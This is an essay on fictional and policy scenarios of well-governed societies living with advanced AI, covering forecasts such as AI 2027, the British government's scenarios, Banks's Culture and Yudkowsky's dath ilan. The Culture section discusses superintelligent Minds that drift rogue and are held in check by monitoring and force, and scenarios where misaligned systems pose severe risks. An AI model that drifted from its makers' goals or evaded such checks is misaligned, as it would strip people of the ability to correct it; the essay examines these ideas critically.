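# Imagined well-governed societies and advanced AI: how such worlds are built, what they are for, and what they can show

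## What imagined well-governed societies are for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), has set several long stories in dath ilan, a parallel Earth whose people are much better than ours at acting together. A few generations before the stories begin, its most trusted thinkers summon the legislators to a secret meeting and ask for halts on several major technologies, far more surveillance, and a hidden project for roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, who would pretend to have burned out or retired. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, a collection of passages from the stories and Yudkowsky's comments on them, makes it fairly clear that the danger behind these requests was advanced AI.

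Dath ilan belongs to a small body of work whose authors imagine a society wiser or better organised than ours and work out how it would live with very capable machines. Some of it is fiction, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich interstellar civilisation that machines administer. Some comes from institutes, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Its overview page, *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, lists a 2022 contest for invented worlds and AI Pathways, a pair of hopeful futures from the Foresight Institute. The most elaborate recent example is *AI 2040*, a history of the years up to superintelligence as the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends they go.

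The practice is much older than computers. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), a traveller attacks the enclosure of English farmland and the hanging of thieves, then describes an island without private property where people work six hours a day. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000, in a United States where the nation owns industry and every citizen receives an equal share of what it produces. Readers founded more than a hundred clubs to bring this about. The British sociologist Ruth Levitas argued in *Utopia as Method* (2013) that such books are a way of reasoning about a society as a whole. Her method has an archaeological part (finding the picture of a good society that political programmes already contain), an ontological part (asking what sort of people a society needs and would produce) and an architectural part (designing its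 institutions in a form that others can criticise). Writers on AI mostly do the architectural part. The question about people is easy to skip but important. According to *dath ilan*, an overview by Yudkowsky's readers, the average inhabitant of that world has an IQ of 143 in Earth terms, so institutions that work there might not work for anyone else.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has fixed the exact boundaries. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British officials from the Government Office for Science, includes two similar levels on its capability scale: AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and AI that outperforms expert humans at virtually all of them.

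Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. One common technique is to train the system on people's ratings of its answers. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, so the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, requires more of what it calls scalable alignment. Such a method must make systems share their developer's goals even where humans can no longer give accurate feedback.

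In a race, rival companies or states develop AI faster than they think safe, for fear of falling behind. Each may prefer that all of them slow down. But one that slows down alone loses its position and still faces whatever its rivals build, so it carries on, and its rivals do the same for the same reason. Much of the invention in these imagined societies is aimed at solving this problem. Dath ilan has a single world government, and the AI Futures Project recommends a deal between the United States and China.

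Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and coherent imaginary society, with its history, institutions and daily life. Zaidi (2019), in *Worldbuilding in Science Fiction, Foresight and Design*, uses "coherence" to mean internal logical consistency. This is a weaker property than plausibility, since a world in which everyone always keeps promises can be consistent but implausible.

### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios, recommendations and fiction

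A story set in 2035 can be a prediction, a test case for officials, a proposal or a novel, and readers may not be able to tell which from a single page. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a much-cited paper in futures studies, sorts scenarios by what their users want to know. Forecasts address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and recommended scenarios address how to reach a specific target, but a novelist need not address any of these questions.

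**Forecasts** describe what their writers expect to happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, on its way to superhuman AI. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it disclaims any recommendation. The team's method suits that goal, since they wrote one period at a time without steering towards a chosen ending, then scrapped the finished draft and did it again. A forecast in story form can follow only one path at a time, and readers easily take its dates too literally. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. Because the story is concrete, people can check it afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but it also got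 many things wrong, according to him and his co-authors, who are not independent judges.

**Exploratory scenarios** set out several possible futures so that planners can try policies against each. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates the method for AI, starts its case with the poor record of prediction. Experts disagree widely and change their answers with the wording of the question, and in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. If planners can't predict which future is coming, they can still look for strategies that work in more than one.

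The British scenarios show how this works. For the original set, in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts picked five important and very uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Discarding the implausible and incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The June 2026 edition keeps this approach but separates out job losses as a sixth factor. Its five futures range from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", where misaligned systems pose severe risks and race dynamics push safety aside. The edition gives no likelihoods for them.

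They also deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the British government. A ministry testing whether its retraining scheme would survive mass unemployment needs a future in which the scheme is not already at work. The scenarios do include good decisions by others (in "Augmented Growth", international standards keep systems mostly secure), but a British official has to take those as given. In a story about a well-governed society, by contrast, good policy is the whole subject.

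Exploratory scenarios can include good policy, as long as it is one of the things that vary. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations before any were removed. One question is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. They do in some scenarios and not in others, so readers can compare them.

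**Recommended scenarios.** A recommended scenario describes events its writers want to happen, so they would assume that the countries agree, and must then explain how that agreement came about. One established way to do this is backcasting, which starts from the desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. Writers can also work forwards from the present, as in AI 2040. Convergence Analysis uses the term "theory of victory" for a description of how the world avoids an AI catastrophe, and finds that researchers have published far less on these than on the catastrophes. It also says that the victory should last. If an arrangement holds the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a scenario that ends after ten good years may end too early.

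**Fiction.** A novelist has no client and no duty to be right, and may not want to live in the world they imagine. But fiction shows readers the people who live there. In Zaidi's example, a scenario may introduce an artificial companion, while science fiction shows what it is like to fall in love with one. She also repeats a common complaint that too many professional scenarios describe a future state without explaining how it came about. A good novel often includes that history, but its plot also needs trouble, which is awkward for anyone describing a place where things go well.

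Real works can fit more than one of these categories. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, places the AI 2040 scenario about halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty. *AI 2027* is a forecast, but it has a second, more hopeful ending because its authors wanted to depict one. When a text is hard to classify, it helps to ask what would make it fail. A forecast fails if events turn out differently. *AI 2040* cannot fail in that way because it already says it is not a best guess about what will happen. It fails if its plan would not have the effects it describes, or if nobody should want those effects.

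### What the authors hope to achieve

The most common complaint is that there are too many dystopias. The Future of Life Institute holds that warnings about technology are plentiful but attractive futures are scarce, and it wants stories to serve as "compass and catalyst" for innovation. Its model is *Star Trek*. Zaidi gives the best anecdote for this view. Martin Luther King Jr. encouraged the actress Nichelle Nichols, who was thinking of leaving the programme, to keep playing an officer in a more equal future, and she later helped NASA recruit its first female and first black American astronauts. The anecdote is weak evidence, though, because nobody collects the cases in which hopeful television changed nothing.

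A related aim is to give people something to work towards. Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that regulating or reacting requires knowing what you are aiming for, and that most people cannot picture AI going well. He adds two more modest uses. A worked-out plan gives voters a minimum standard for judging a politician's proposal, such as a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, because they can ask whether it leads anywhere as good. The plan is also ready when a crisis comes, as Milton Friedman advised anyone with an unpopular idea to ensure. Zaidi (2022) expects that people will find it easier to rush towards a better world once they can see the paths to it. Her earlier paper credits the thought to Ray Bradbury's story "The Toynbee Convector", in which a man falsely claims to have travelled to a splendid future and everyone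 sets about building it. If the purpose is to motivate people, then, accuracy hardly matters, and bad causes can use the technique as well as good ones.

Accuracy matters to authors who want to find out whether a plan would work. The AI Futures Project thinks that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* complained that the group's own story reads a bit like a fairy tale, with leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed, but suggested that its optimism might sell better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the goal had been careful analysis rather than persuasion. The two aims conflict because an analyst should examine closely where the plan might fail, while someone trying to inspire the public has reason to pass over those weaknesses.

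Other authors want to examine institutions that nobody has tried. No country can run a trial of world government, or of dath ilan's annual festival for rehearsing the overthrow of the state, but a writer can describe one and let readers look for flaws. *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (Finn, 2025) describes a project that publishes stories about near futures and has policy and scientific experts write non-fiction replies. Stories rarely surprise their authors in the ways that experiments can surprise experimenters. The experts' replies are the part of the project most likely to do this, and contact with the people concerned can do it too. Zaidi reports that the designer Alex McDowell helped a settled and impoverished Bedouin community imagine its life ten years ahead, from housing to new crops. By McDowell's own account, people are now putting the ideas into practice.

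Finally, an imagined society can reveal what the real one lacks. More sends a European to a better-run island and has him compare Europe unfavorably with it. Yudkowsky instead sends characters from a better-run society, dath ilan, to worse-run worlds. Dath ilan has hidden its history from its people, so these characters have little idea what a badly coordinated society looks like, and they are baffled by failures that readers stopped noticing long ago. Their confusion draws attention to those failures even if dath ilan could never exist.

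### Stipulations and derived results

Some things are true in an imagined world only because the author decided so. These stipulations differ from derived results, which the author argues would follow from them. Readers can take inspiration from an invented society without making this distinction, but they need it to learn about policy.

Suppose an author invents a country, Orvane, with ten AI companies. The law requires each company to publish every dangerous fault it finds in its systems. Each finds two faults a year, no two companies find the same one, and a fault in one company's system is present in all the others. Every company therefore learns of twenty faults a year instead of two, and the author concludes that Orvane has fewer accidents than a country where companies keep their findings to themselves. The author stipulates the law and the starting numbers, and derives the twenty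 faults and the lower number of accidents from them. The conclusion about accidents also depends on an unstated assumption that companies repair the faults they know about.

Orvane's law is stipulated, so a critic cannot sensibly dispute that it exists, but she can object that companies will search less hard if they must publish what they find. If each company now finds *f* faults a year, each learns of 10*f*, which is more than the old figure of two as long as *f* is above 0.2. So the law still helps if searching falls by less than nine tenths. The author learns from this that the conclusion is sturdier than the critic supposed, and the two can now argue about how far searching would fall. If the author instead answers that companies in Orvane are too conscientious to slacken, that adds a stipulation. The result is then about a country with both this law and unusually conscientious companies,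 which makes it less useful to anyone who has only the law to work with.

Recommended scenarios sometimes separate what they stipulate from what they predict. AI 2040 recommends carrying out its plan and predicts the later effects. Its America is wise "by narrative fiat", as *Introducing Plan A* puts it, but America's rivals must behave believably, so the scenario has to argue that China would consent. Even a sound derivation shows only what would follow if the stipulations held, which leaves open whether an ideal society can guide an imperfect one.

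Readers of fiction usually have to work out for themselves what follows from the premise and what the author chose. At dath ilan's secret meeting, the legislators could in principle pass the full reasoning on to the 324 elected Representatives, but they have no safeguards yet to stop it spreading, and explaining it would add to the danger. Given a dangerous idea, the case for secrecy more or less follows. But Yudkowsky chose to make the people keeping the secret competent and honest. One of his characters reflects that if these guardians were corrupt, they could be steering the whole civilisation and nobody would know.

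## The Culture: a society administered by machines

Ordinary people in the Culture have to trust machines that are far cleverer than they are and run almost everything, whereas in dath ilan they have to trust a few secretive humans.

Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), a Scottish novelist and socialist, invented the Culture. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, counts nine novels set in its universe, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), plus a novella and a couple of short stories. Banks explained in an interview with Roberts (2014) that he had made up a formidable warrior for *Use of Weapons*, wanted him on the side of the good guys, and needed a decent employer for him. He had not set out to design an ideal society. Banks (1994) gives the fullest account of how the Culture works in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that the writer Ken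 MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him.

### How the Culture works

The Culture is a loose federation about nine thousand years old. Seven or eight humanoid species and their machines belong to it (Earth does not). Its thirty trillion people live mostly on Orbitals, spinning rings three million kilometres across that can each hold perhaps 50 billion. The most powerful machines are the Minds, superintelligent AIs. A Mind often runs an Orbital from a hub at its centre, managing transport, factories and communications. Starships also have Minds and need no crew. Banks compares the Mind to a brain and the ship to its body. The Culture also includes drones, conscious machines about as intelligent as a person.

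The Culture has no money. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* quotes at length a passage of *Consider Phlebas* in which Banks dismisses money as a crude and over-complicated form of rationing, and the Culture produces so much that it has nothing to ration. Human work is more or less a hobby. Banks assumes that a system well below the level of consciousness can do any job in a factory, so conscious machines don't do the drudgery either. They are citizens who vote, and wiping out an AI's personality counts as murder.

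The Culture relies on manners instead of laws. Rude people stop getting party invitations and find sarcastic articles about themselves on the information network. A murderer is offered treatment and given a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for the rest of their life to make sure they never kill again. *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017) treats this as a case of technology changing social structure, since the slap-drone replaces a criminal justice system. But Banks does not explain who decides which people get one, a decision someone must still make.

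Politics in the Culture consists of referenda. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. The hub or another machine usually carries out the decision, and humans take turns as liaison officers. Banks says that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. Votes count for less on a starship, where even the most arrogant craft will "at least pretend to listen" if its guests want a detour to watch a supernova. Damnjanović adds that *Excession* (1996) somewhat undermines the idea that the Culture makes decisions by referendum.

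Some of the Culture's mechanisms don't need wise rulers. Its people can change sex over about a year by wanting to. If society treats women worse than men, Banks reasons, more people will become men, and the imbalance will create growing pressure for equal treatment until the numbers even out. Banks stipulates the ability to change sex and derives the pressure from it, but the derivation is shaky. Although a growing imbalance would expose the unfairness, it would also shrink the group with the most reason to complain, and that group could remain small and badly treated for a long time.

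### Does living in space make people free?

Banks presents the Culture as the sort of civilisation that thrives once people move off planets. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious town and starve it. A ship or space habitat has to supply nearly everything it needs and may be able to move away, so a distant government has little to withhold from it. The government could still destroy the habitat, but it would lose whatever the habitat produced, and Banks thinks that killing a hundred rebels creates two or three hundred in their place. Inside the habitat, people depend on each other to stay alive, which he expects to change how they treat property. He sums up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without" and says that in the long run it does not depend on the social and economic conditions people start from.

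He concedes that a well-equipped state might win, and assumes that one did at some point before the Culture was founded. He replies that the state has to win every time, while the rebels need to win only once. This is right if the odds stay the same. If each revolt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But a state that survives a revolt can learn from it. If the chance of success starts at 5% and halves after every defeat, the chance that any revolt succeeds stays below 10%, no matter how many there are.

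Banks's argument also requires that habitats stay free once they break free. Suppose that in each century a controlled habitat breaks free with probability *a*, and a free one is captured with probability *b*. The share of free habitats then settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Banks is right that the starting point stops mattering, but most habitats end up free only if capture is less likely than escape, and living in a vacuum doesn't guarantee that.

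The claim about life inside a habitat looks weaker still. People who would die without an air supply have a strong reason to cooperate, but whoever controls that supply has a strong hold over them. Banks's own starships, where the Mind runs everything and the guests make suggestions, are not obviously socialist. Abundance helps, since it leaves people little reason to fight over property, but it doesn't settle who controls the machines that produce it. A state with obedient superintelligent machines could perhaps watch every habitat and stop revolts before they began. The Culture developed AI at around the time it moved into space, and its AIs cooperated with its people, so the argument from space probably works only if the machines are friendly.

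### Where the benevolence comes from

The stories assume that AI exists and, mostly, that it has goodwill towards humans. Banks says that the designers of a new AI, who are themselves AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, give it a wish to live, to experience and to understand, and some enjoyment of existing and thinking. He does not list concern for humans. He argues only that AIs would quite possibly agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that their makers may be able to design the software with this in mind. He also guesses that any self-respecting AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (Boris the Brave, 2025) points out that the novels contain plenty of superintelligences that do not share the Culture's values, so intelligence alone can't explain why the Minds are kind.

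The Culture's founding might explain why the Minds are benevolent, but Banks never wrote about it in any detail. In the essay he calls it an untold story, more troubled than the Culture's later manner would suggest. In 2010 he told Roberts that he had never worked out how much conflict it involved, and that his real interest was in the fully formed Culture. He also thought it was too early to debate the character of future AIs. The Minds' benevolence is therefore the biggest stipulation in the books, whereas AI 2040 at least tries to describe a gradual handover of power to AI.

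The Culture has arrangements for machines that turn out badly. A few develop personality problems like those of its human megalomaniacs, and Banks has them choose between cooperative redesign, a more limited role and a constrained exile. In *Excession*, according to Boris the Brave, Minds occasionally drift far enough to go rogue, and the Culture destroys them. He infers that the Minds have not solved alignment and keep order by strength and monitoring. A commenter on a forum copy of *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* replies that the Minds probably can align anything less intelligent than themselves, but not their equals. On either view, everyone's safety depends on the good Minds being stronger than the bad ones. That protection would fail if all the Minds had the same flaw, or if one got far ahead of the rest. Humans could do little about it, since machines carry out the votes and fly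 the ships.

### Are the humans pets?

Banks raised this objection himself. In the essay, he describes the status of humans aboard a starship as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies because he cannot stand a society ruled by machines. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes how the story gradually undermines Horza's prejudices until he realises he has been on the wrong side. His objection to rule by machines could still be right even if he chose the wrong side in the war.

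Part of the complaint is about power. Boris the Brave finds it suspicious that such a vast population apparently has no sociopaths or dangerous cults, and that nobody raises an army of clones. He concludes that the Minds must control what people are like, probably through their genes. Banks explains some of this more innocently. Megalomaniacs exist in the Culture, for example, but most of them find elaborate games more satisfying than conquest. Banks comes close to conceding the rest, joking that his humanoids seem to exhibit no real greed, stupidity or bigotry. He told Roberts that our own species might have no hope of becoming like the Culture unless it removed any genes for xenophobia. He also admitted that Marain, the Culture's designed language, isn't really culturally neutral, because it encourages people to think rationally and humanely. The New Atlantis' *Ambiguous Utopia 2* describes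 Marain as subtle but powerful training in "correct" ideology. As with dath ilan, the fiction stipulates what people are like as well as how institutions work.

Many defenders accept the loss of power and think it worthwhile. The same commenter on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* says that if his life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess, he would let the chess program Stockfish choose the moves. He also thinks that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions would have lost its war against the Idirans. The comparison is a good one, but Stockfish is useful only because it is designed to win the game he wants to win. Banks stipulated that the Minds share humans' goals in the same way.

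Yudkowsky has a different complaint, which would apply even if the Minds were perfectly kind. He compares the Culture to Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, although Aslan could have done it alone. The Minds can likewise do everything better than the humans, who still want to be needed. Banks writes in *Consider Phlebas* that the sole justification for the Culture's comfortable life is its good works, which Contact, its diplomatic branch, carries out by interfering in less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky answers that a life worth living needs no such justification, that there may eventually be no one left to help, and that the Minds would do the rescuing faster. He would prefer to keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field, at least until people had grown into Minds. Failing that, he would change the emotional makeup of human-level minds so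 that they did not feel overshadowed.

Banks's answer is partly that people can enjoy doing things without being the best at them. He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they find it fulfilling, even though they know almost any Mind could do it better. In the essay he adds that the Culture can adjust how much supervision its machines require to match people's wish to contribute. This partly concedes that people aren't needed, because they would be useful only in the sense that somebody had left them something to do.

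A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* argued that humans would still be useful because of comparative advantage. Even if Minds are better at every job, both sides can gain when humans specialise in whatever they are least bad at and trade. Another reader replied with an example in which one unit of resources supports either a Mind, which can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, or a human, who can make one widget or one gadget. Two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, while a Mind and a human can produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Trade may be a reason to deal with humans who already exist and use no resources, but it is no reason to spend resources on them. The Culture's humans seem to be there because the Minds like having them around.

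Unlike most pets, people in the Culture can leave. Individuals may renounce it for a civilisation that suits them better, and when ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a Peace faction of millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals broke away. This freedom is probably the best answer in Banks to the charge that the Culture's humans are pets, but leaving has serious drawbacks for an individual. Someone who leaves loses access to the Culture's technology, in a society where people normally live for at least 350 years, and Contact supervises their arrival wherever they go.

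### The Culture as a goal for AI companies

According to the blog Educating Silicon, the Culture is by far the most common answer when people are asked what a good future after AI looks like, even though humanity in it is "in some senses disempowered". Boris the Brave wrote his 2025 essay in response to people who wanted more fiction like it. The heads of technology companies are fond of it too. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), Boucher and McAvan report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series the best picture of a future after AGI, that Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club, and that Elon Musk's family office is named Excession. Musk told a conference in 2024 that AI would probably bring about Banks's "space socialism", as Language Log's *The future of AI* notes.

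Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes more of an argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay on how much good AI could do. He ends it with two paragraphs on the Culture, and in a note he defends science fiction as one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future. He calls the Culture's values a winning strategy because he thinks they are the sum of many small decisions with clear moral force and tend to pull everyone onto the same side. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a discussion on the site MetaFilter, picked out this passage.

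His example is *The Player of Games*, in which Gurgeh, a champion player from the Culture, visits an empire that allots rank through an immensely complicated game. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses. This is weak evidence because Banks decided who would win. It also isn't a clean thought experiment, because the Minds manipulated Gurgeh into going and a drone guarded him throughout. Another commenter on *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* points out that the Minds could have crushed the empire by force. To find out whether the Culture's values win by their own appeal, we would need a story in which the Culture was no stronger than its rivals.

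Continuations' *Machina Deus*, a post on an investor's blog, says Amodei's essay shows a deep longing to submit to gods. That seems unfair to the passage on the Culture, where he credits basic human intuitions such as fairness and cooperation. Boucher and McAvan make the more serious charge that the Culture lets executives excuse lost jobs and authoritarian politics as steps toward a benevolent future. They find a model for this in Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which does bad things for good ends. They show that executives like the books and could use them this way, but not that the books changed anyone's decisions, and they themselves deny that the fiction determines what companies do.

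Banks might have objected on other grounds. He told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and he asked how libertarian readers had missed the absence of money and private property in the Culture. Nobody owns a Mind, either. Banks thought that becoming like the Culture would require us to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", and that is hard to reconcile with selling access to them.

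## Dath ilan: a civilisation that slows and hides the technology

Dath ilan has built nothing like a Mind, and the average person there has never heard that it is possible. A few people at the top recognised the danger some generations ago, slowed the technology down and kept the reason secret.

### From an April Fools' joke to *Project Lawful*

Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan on 1 April 2014, in a Tumblr post called "My April Fools' Day Confession". He claimed to be an unremarkable man from dath ilan who had woken up in Eliezer Yudkowsky's body, and said his best-known ideas came from what everybody learned there. He guessed that if his arrival had any purpose, it was to handle "Earth's intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better ones), so he hadn't tried to bring over the rest of his civilisation.

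According to the readers' overview *dath ilan*, Yudkowsky added detail to the world and changed some of its backstory in a later April Fools' post. He then rebuilt it as his "medianworld", which GreaterWrong's *Medianworld* defines as what the world would be like if you were the median person and everyone else varied around you. An ordinary child moved from dath ilan to Earth would supposedly grow up to invent the same decision theory Yudkowsky did.

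Most of the detail about dath ilan comes from glowfic, a form of fiction in which two or more authors take turns writing for their own characters. The Glowfic Wiki lists two stories by Yudkowsky and an author called Alicorn about Thellim, a dath ilani matchmaker who finds herself in other worlds. Yudkowsky wrote the much longer *Project Lawful*, also known as *planecrash*, with an author called lintamande. Its hero, Keltham, lands in Cheliax, a totalitarian state ruled by Hell, and spends much of his time explaining his own world to students there, who are clever, suspicious and used to bad government. Because there is a second author, the other characters can ask Keltham questions that Yudkowsky might not have thought to ask.

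Yudkowsky changed the setting over time and never set out its whole AI policy in one place, so readers have to combine details from different works. The stalled computers come from the 2014 post, and the secret meeting comes from the later fiction.

### The institutions

Dath ilan has about a billion people, one world government (Governance) and many cities with their own local arrangements. For generations, Governance has paid clever and altruistic people to have more children, though it does not forbid anyone from having children. Keltham is one of the people it declined to pay, and he resents it. Dath ilan's high average intelligence is therefore partly a result of its institutions, as well as a reason they work. A society that adopted the same institutions now would start without that advantage.

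Everyone learns economics, decision theory and habits of careful reasoning at school. One exercise, which Keltham remembers from childhood, is to imagine educated people on an empty plain and work out what government they would invent. The imagined people would soon notice that nobody has much reason to sow crops if anyone may eat them, so they agree to act as if each crop carried an imaginary tag pointing to whoever grew it. They then add tags on land, then trades, then contracts that take effect only when both sides have agreed.

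Young Keltham thought that voluntary trade made the whole system fair. His teacher asked him to suppose that, after a long series of voluntary trades, a woman called Elzbeth owned all the land in the world. The teacher then asked why the children of the next generation should go on respecting her ownership when they would get nothing from it. Keltham reluctantly conceded the point. In dath ilan, people rent land at the price it would fetch unimproved, and everyone is born with a share in the rents. Governance spends the money on things such as elections and oversight of the police. When Keltham demanded to see the accounts, he was given an illustrated children's version.

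The same lessons explain why dath ilan has representatives. Some of its cities have tried direct democracy, which works well enough with fifty voters. With ten thousand, people can't pay enough attention to every question, so they defer to supposed experts and lose control of the outcome. The whole world has 324 Representatives, roughly one for every three million people, and above them are the Nine Legislators. Most decisions never reach them, because individuals and cities run their own affairs within a few worldwide rules, such as a ban on threatening children into unpaid labour.

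Dath ilan relies heavily on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price can be read as a probability. For example, a contract might pay one coin if voters later judge a policy a mistake. If it sells for 0.8 coins, traders collectively put the chance of that judgement at 80%. Governance subsidises markets on its policies to give informed people a reason to bet. The LessWrong essay *prediction markets are inputs not the cognition layer* argues that admirers focus too much on the markets themselves. It considers the way dath ilan's institutions connect thinking to decisions more important, so that someone is responsible for working out what a choice will lead to before it is made.

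The Keepers are the hardest institution to assess. They undergo far more rigorous training in reasoning than anyone else. They handle infohazards, meaning information that does harm by being known, and act as a counterweight to Governance. *dath ilan* describes how the local equivalent of Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, talked to the Keepers before eventually telling Governance about her idea for nuclear weapons. Keepers rarely give orders. Instead, they place bets in the policy markets, often without explanation, and other people take the hint. According to Keltham, "what the Keepers bid against, largely doesn't get done".

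### The response to AI

The highest Keeper first went to the Nine Legislators in secret. Shortly afterwards, with them beside her, she told an emergency closed assembly of the 324 Representatives that Civilization had to "turn much of its effort away from thriving, and toward surviving".

Her requests depend on one another. A halt on a technology does little if any workshop can ignore it, so she also asked for surveillance. The halts gave the hidden project time to do its work. A fifth of all smart people, including those not yet born, were to work on it under maximum security. Their pretended burnouts presumably mattered because everybody else could have inferred that the field was important if they saw the ablest people rushing into it.

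Yudkowsky doesn't say how clever someone must be to count. If the threshold is the top 5% of a billion people, a fifth of that group is ten million, or 1% of the population. Keltham once estimated that Governance could be hiding at most about 2% of the economy, unless a great many outsiders were helping to falsify the data. Ten million hidden workers would fit within that limit, but only barely if they were much more productive than average.

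The highest Keeper never names the danger in this scene. When a reader asked Yudkowsky about the parallel Earth's biggest problem, he said he would assume that its most serious people saw AGI as a big one, "given the degree to which nobody ever talked about it". The narrator of the 2014 post says that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and he is reasonably certain that dath ilan could have made faster chips if its leaders had thought it wise. In *Project Lawful* the Keepers also restrict the supply of people trained in computer science. They bid against teaching average children more of it once the next generation is slightly cleverer, and the only reason they give is that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. Keltham doesn't know why, but guesses that the subject damages how some people think.

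Dath ilan also hid its own past, putting away the old books and mothballing the old cities at great expense. The official reason is secret even from Keltham, who wonders whether hiding the past protects people from learning about gods. Readers often treat it as part of the AI policy, which fits, since a history of computing would show how fast the machines used to improve. The Glowfic Wiki's page *dath ilan* notes that the hidden history is absent from Yudkowsky's posts outside the collaborative fiction.

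### Working out a secret from what nobody says

In these passages, Yudkowsky has characters who have left dath ilan realise that something was missing there, and he never shows an AI laboratory. "Nobody talked about nanotechnology, or superviruses, or advanced machine intelligence," the 2014 narrator recalls, and he is sure that the serious people had enough imagination to think of all three. Once Keltham is in a world with gods, he notices that beings far more capable than humans are an obvious thing to speculate about, with plenty of interesting consequences. Lots of people at home must have had the thought, yet he knows none of the standard speculations.

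This is good reasoning, but it works only because dath ilan trains everyone to follow ideas to their conclusions. Somebody there would have thought of thinking machines, so if nobody talks about them, there must be another reason. In a medieval village, the same silence would most likely mean that nobody had thought of them.

The second clue is that the schools teach certain lessons suspiciously often. One is orthogonality, the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Another is Goodhart's Curse, roughly the claim that optimising hard for an imperfect measure of what you want tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong. Yudkowsky says the authorities present these lessons as being about hypothetical aliens and economic problems. The 2014 narrator also remembers surprising publicity for the theory of agents that can modify themselves. He thinks the purpose was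 to get as many people as possible to look at the basic theory the AI developers were using.

Dath ilan publishes some of the mathematics but hides its purpose. This is a sensible compromise, since a mistake in the theory could be fatal and outsiders might catch it. But it also gives clever people most of what they need to work out the secret. The narrator found that his schooling let him draw many correct conclusions as soon as anybody on Earth mentioned the possibility of AGI.

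Several readers doubted that the arrangement could last. One argued that the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) stops only if everyone agrees to stop it, which would be conspicuous. Such an agreement is easier under dath ilan's world government than it would be on Earth, because a company can't move to a country with laxer rules. Dath ilan also needs to hide only the reason for the slowdown, and people who know no history have little idea how fast computers should improve.

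Leaks are a harder objection to answer. Suppose the project has ten million members, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of letting the secret slip. That makes ten leaks a year, or 750 over 75 years. The secret can survive only if the people who hear it also keep quiet. Another reader defended the story on roughly these grounds, saying that even the fringes would go quiet in a culture where intellectuals understood why they shouldn't discuss something publicly. Perhaps they would, but that is a stipulation about what dath ilani are like.

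### The 97 per cent price

People in dath ilan practise cryonics, cooling and storing the bodies of their dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. "About a hundred people every year die for real," a dath ilani explains. Even a murderer can call a government service, the Surreptitious Head Removers, to have the victim's head preserved, and the court is not allowed to consider the missing head.

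Prediction markets put the chance that these people will eventually come back at 97%. The speaker calls this ridiculously high for anything so far off, but Keepers may trade in these markets. He says the figure is the chance that the preserved people actually live again, after everything that could go wrong, not just the chance that revival is possible in principle or that Civilization lasts long enough to attempt it. The Keepers apparently think they could make thirty claims like this and be wrong once.

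Revival requires some civilisation to survive and carry it out, so the chance of survival must be at least 97%. It must be higher than that, because other things could fail too. If revival depends on four independent and equally likely conditions (the preservation was good enough, the bodies stay safe, the civilisation survives and someone develops the technology), each needs a probability of 0.97^(1/4), or about 99.2%. If instead survival is the only doubt and revival takes a century, the risk of catastrophe has to average about 0.03% a year.

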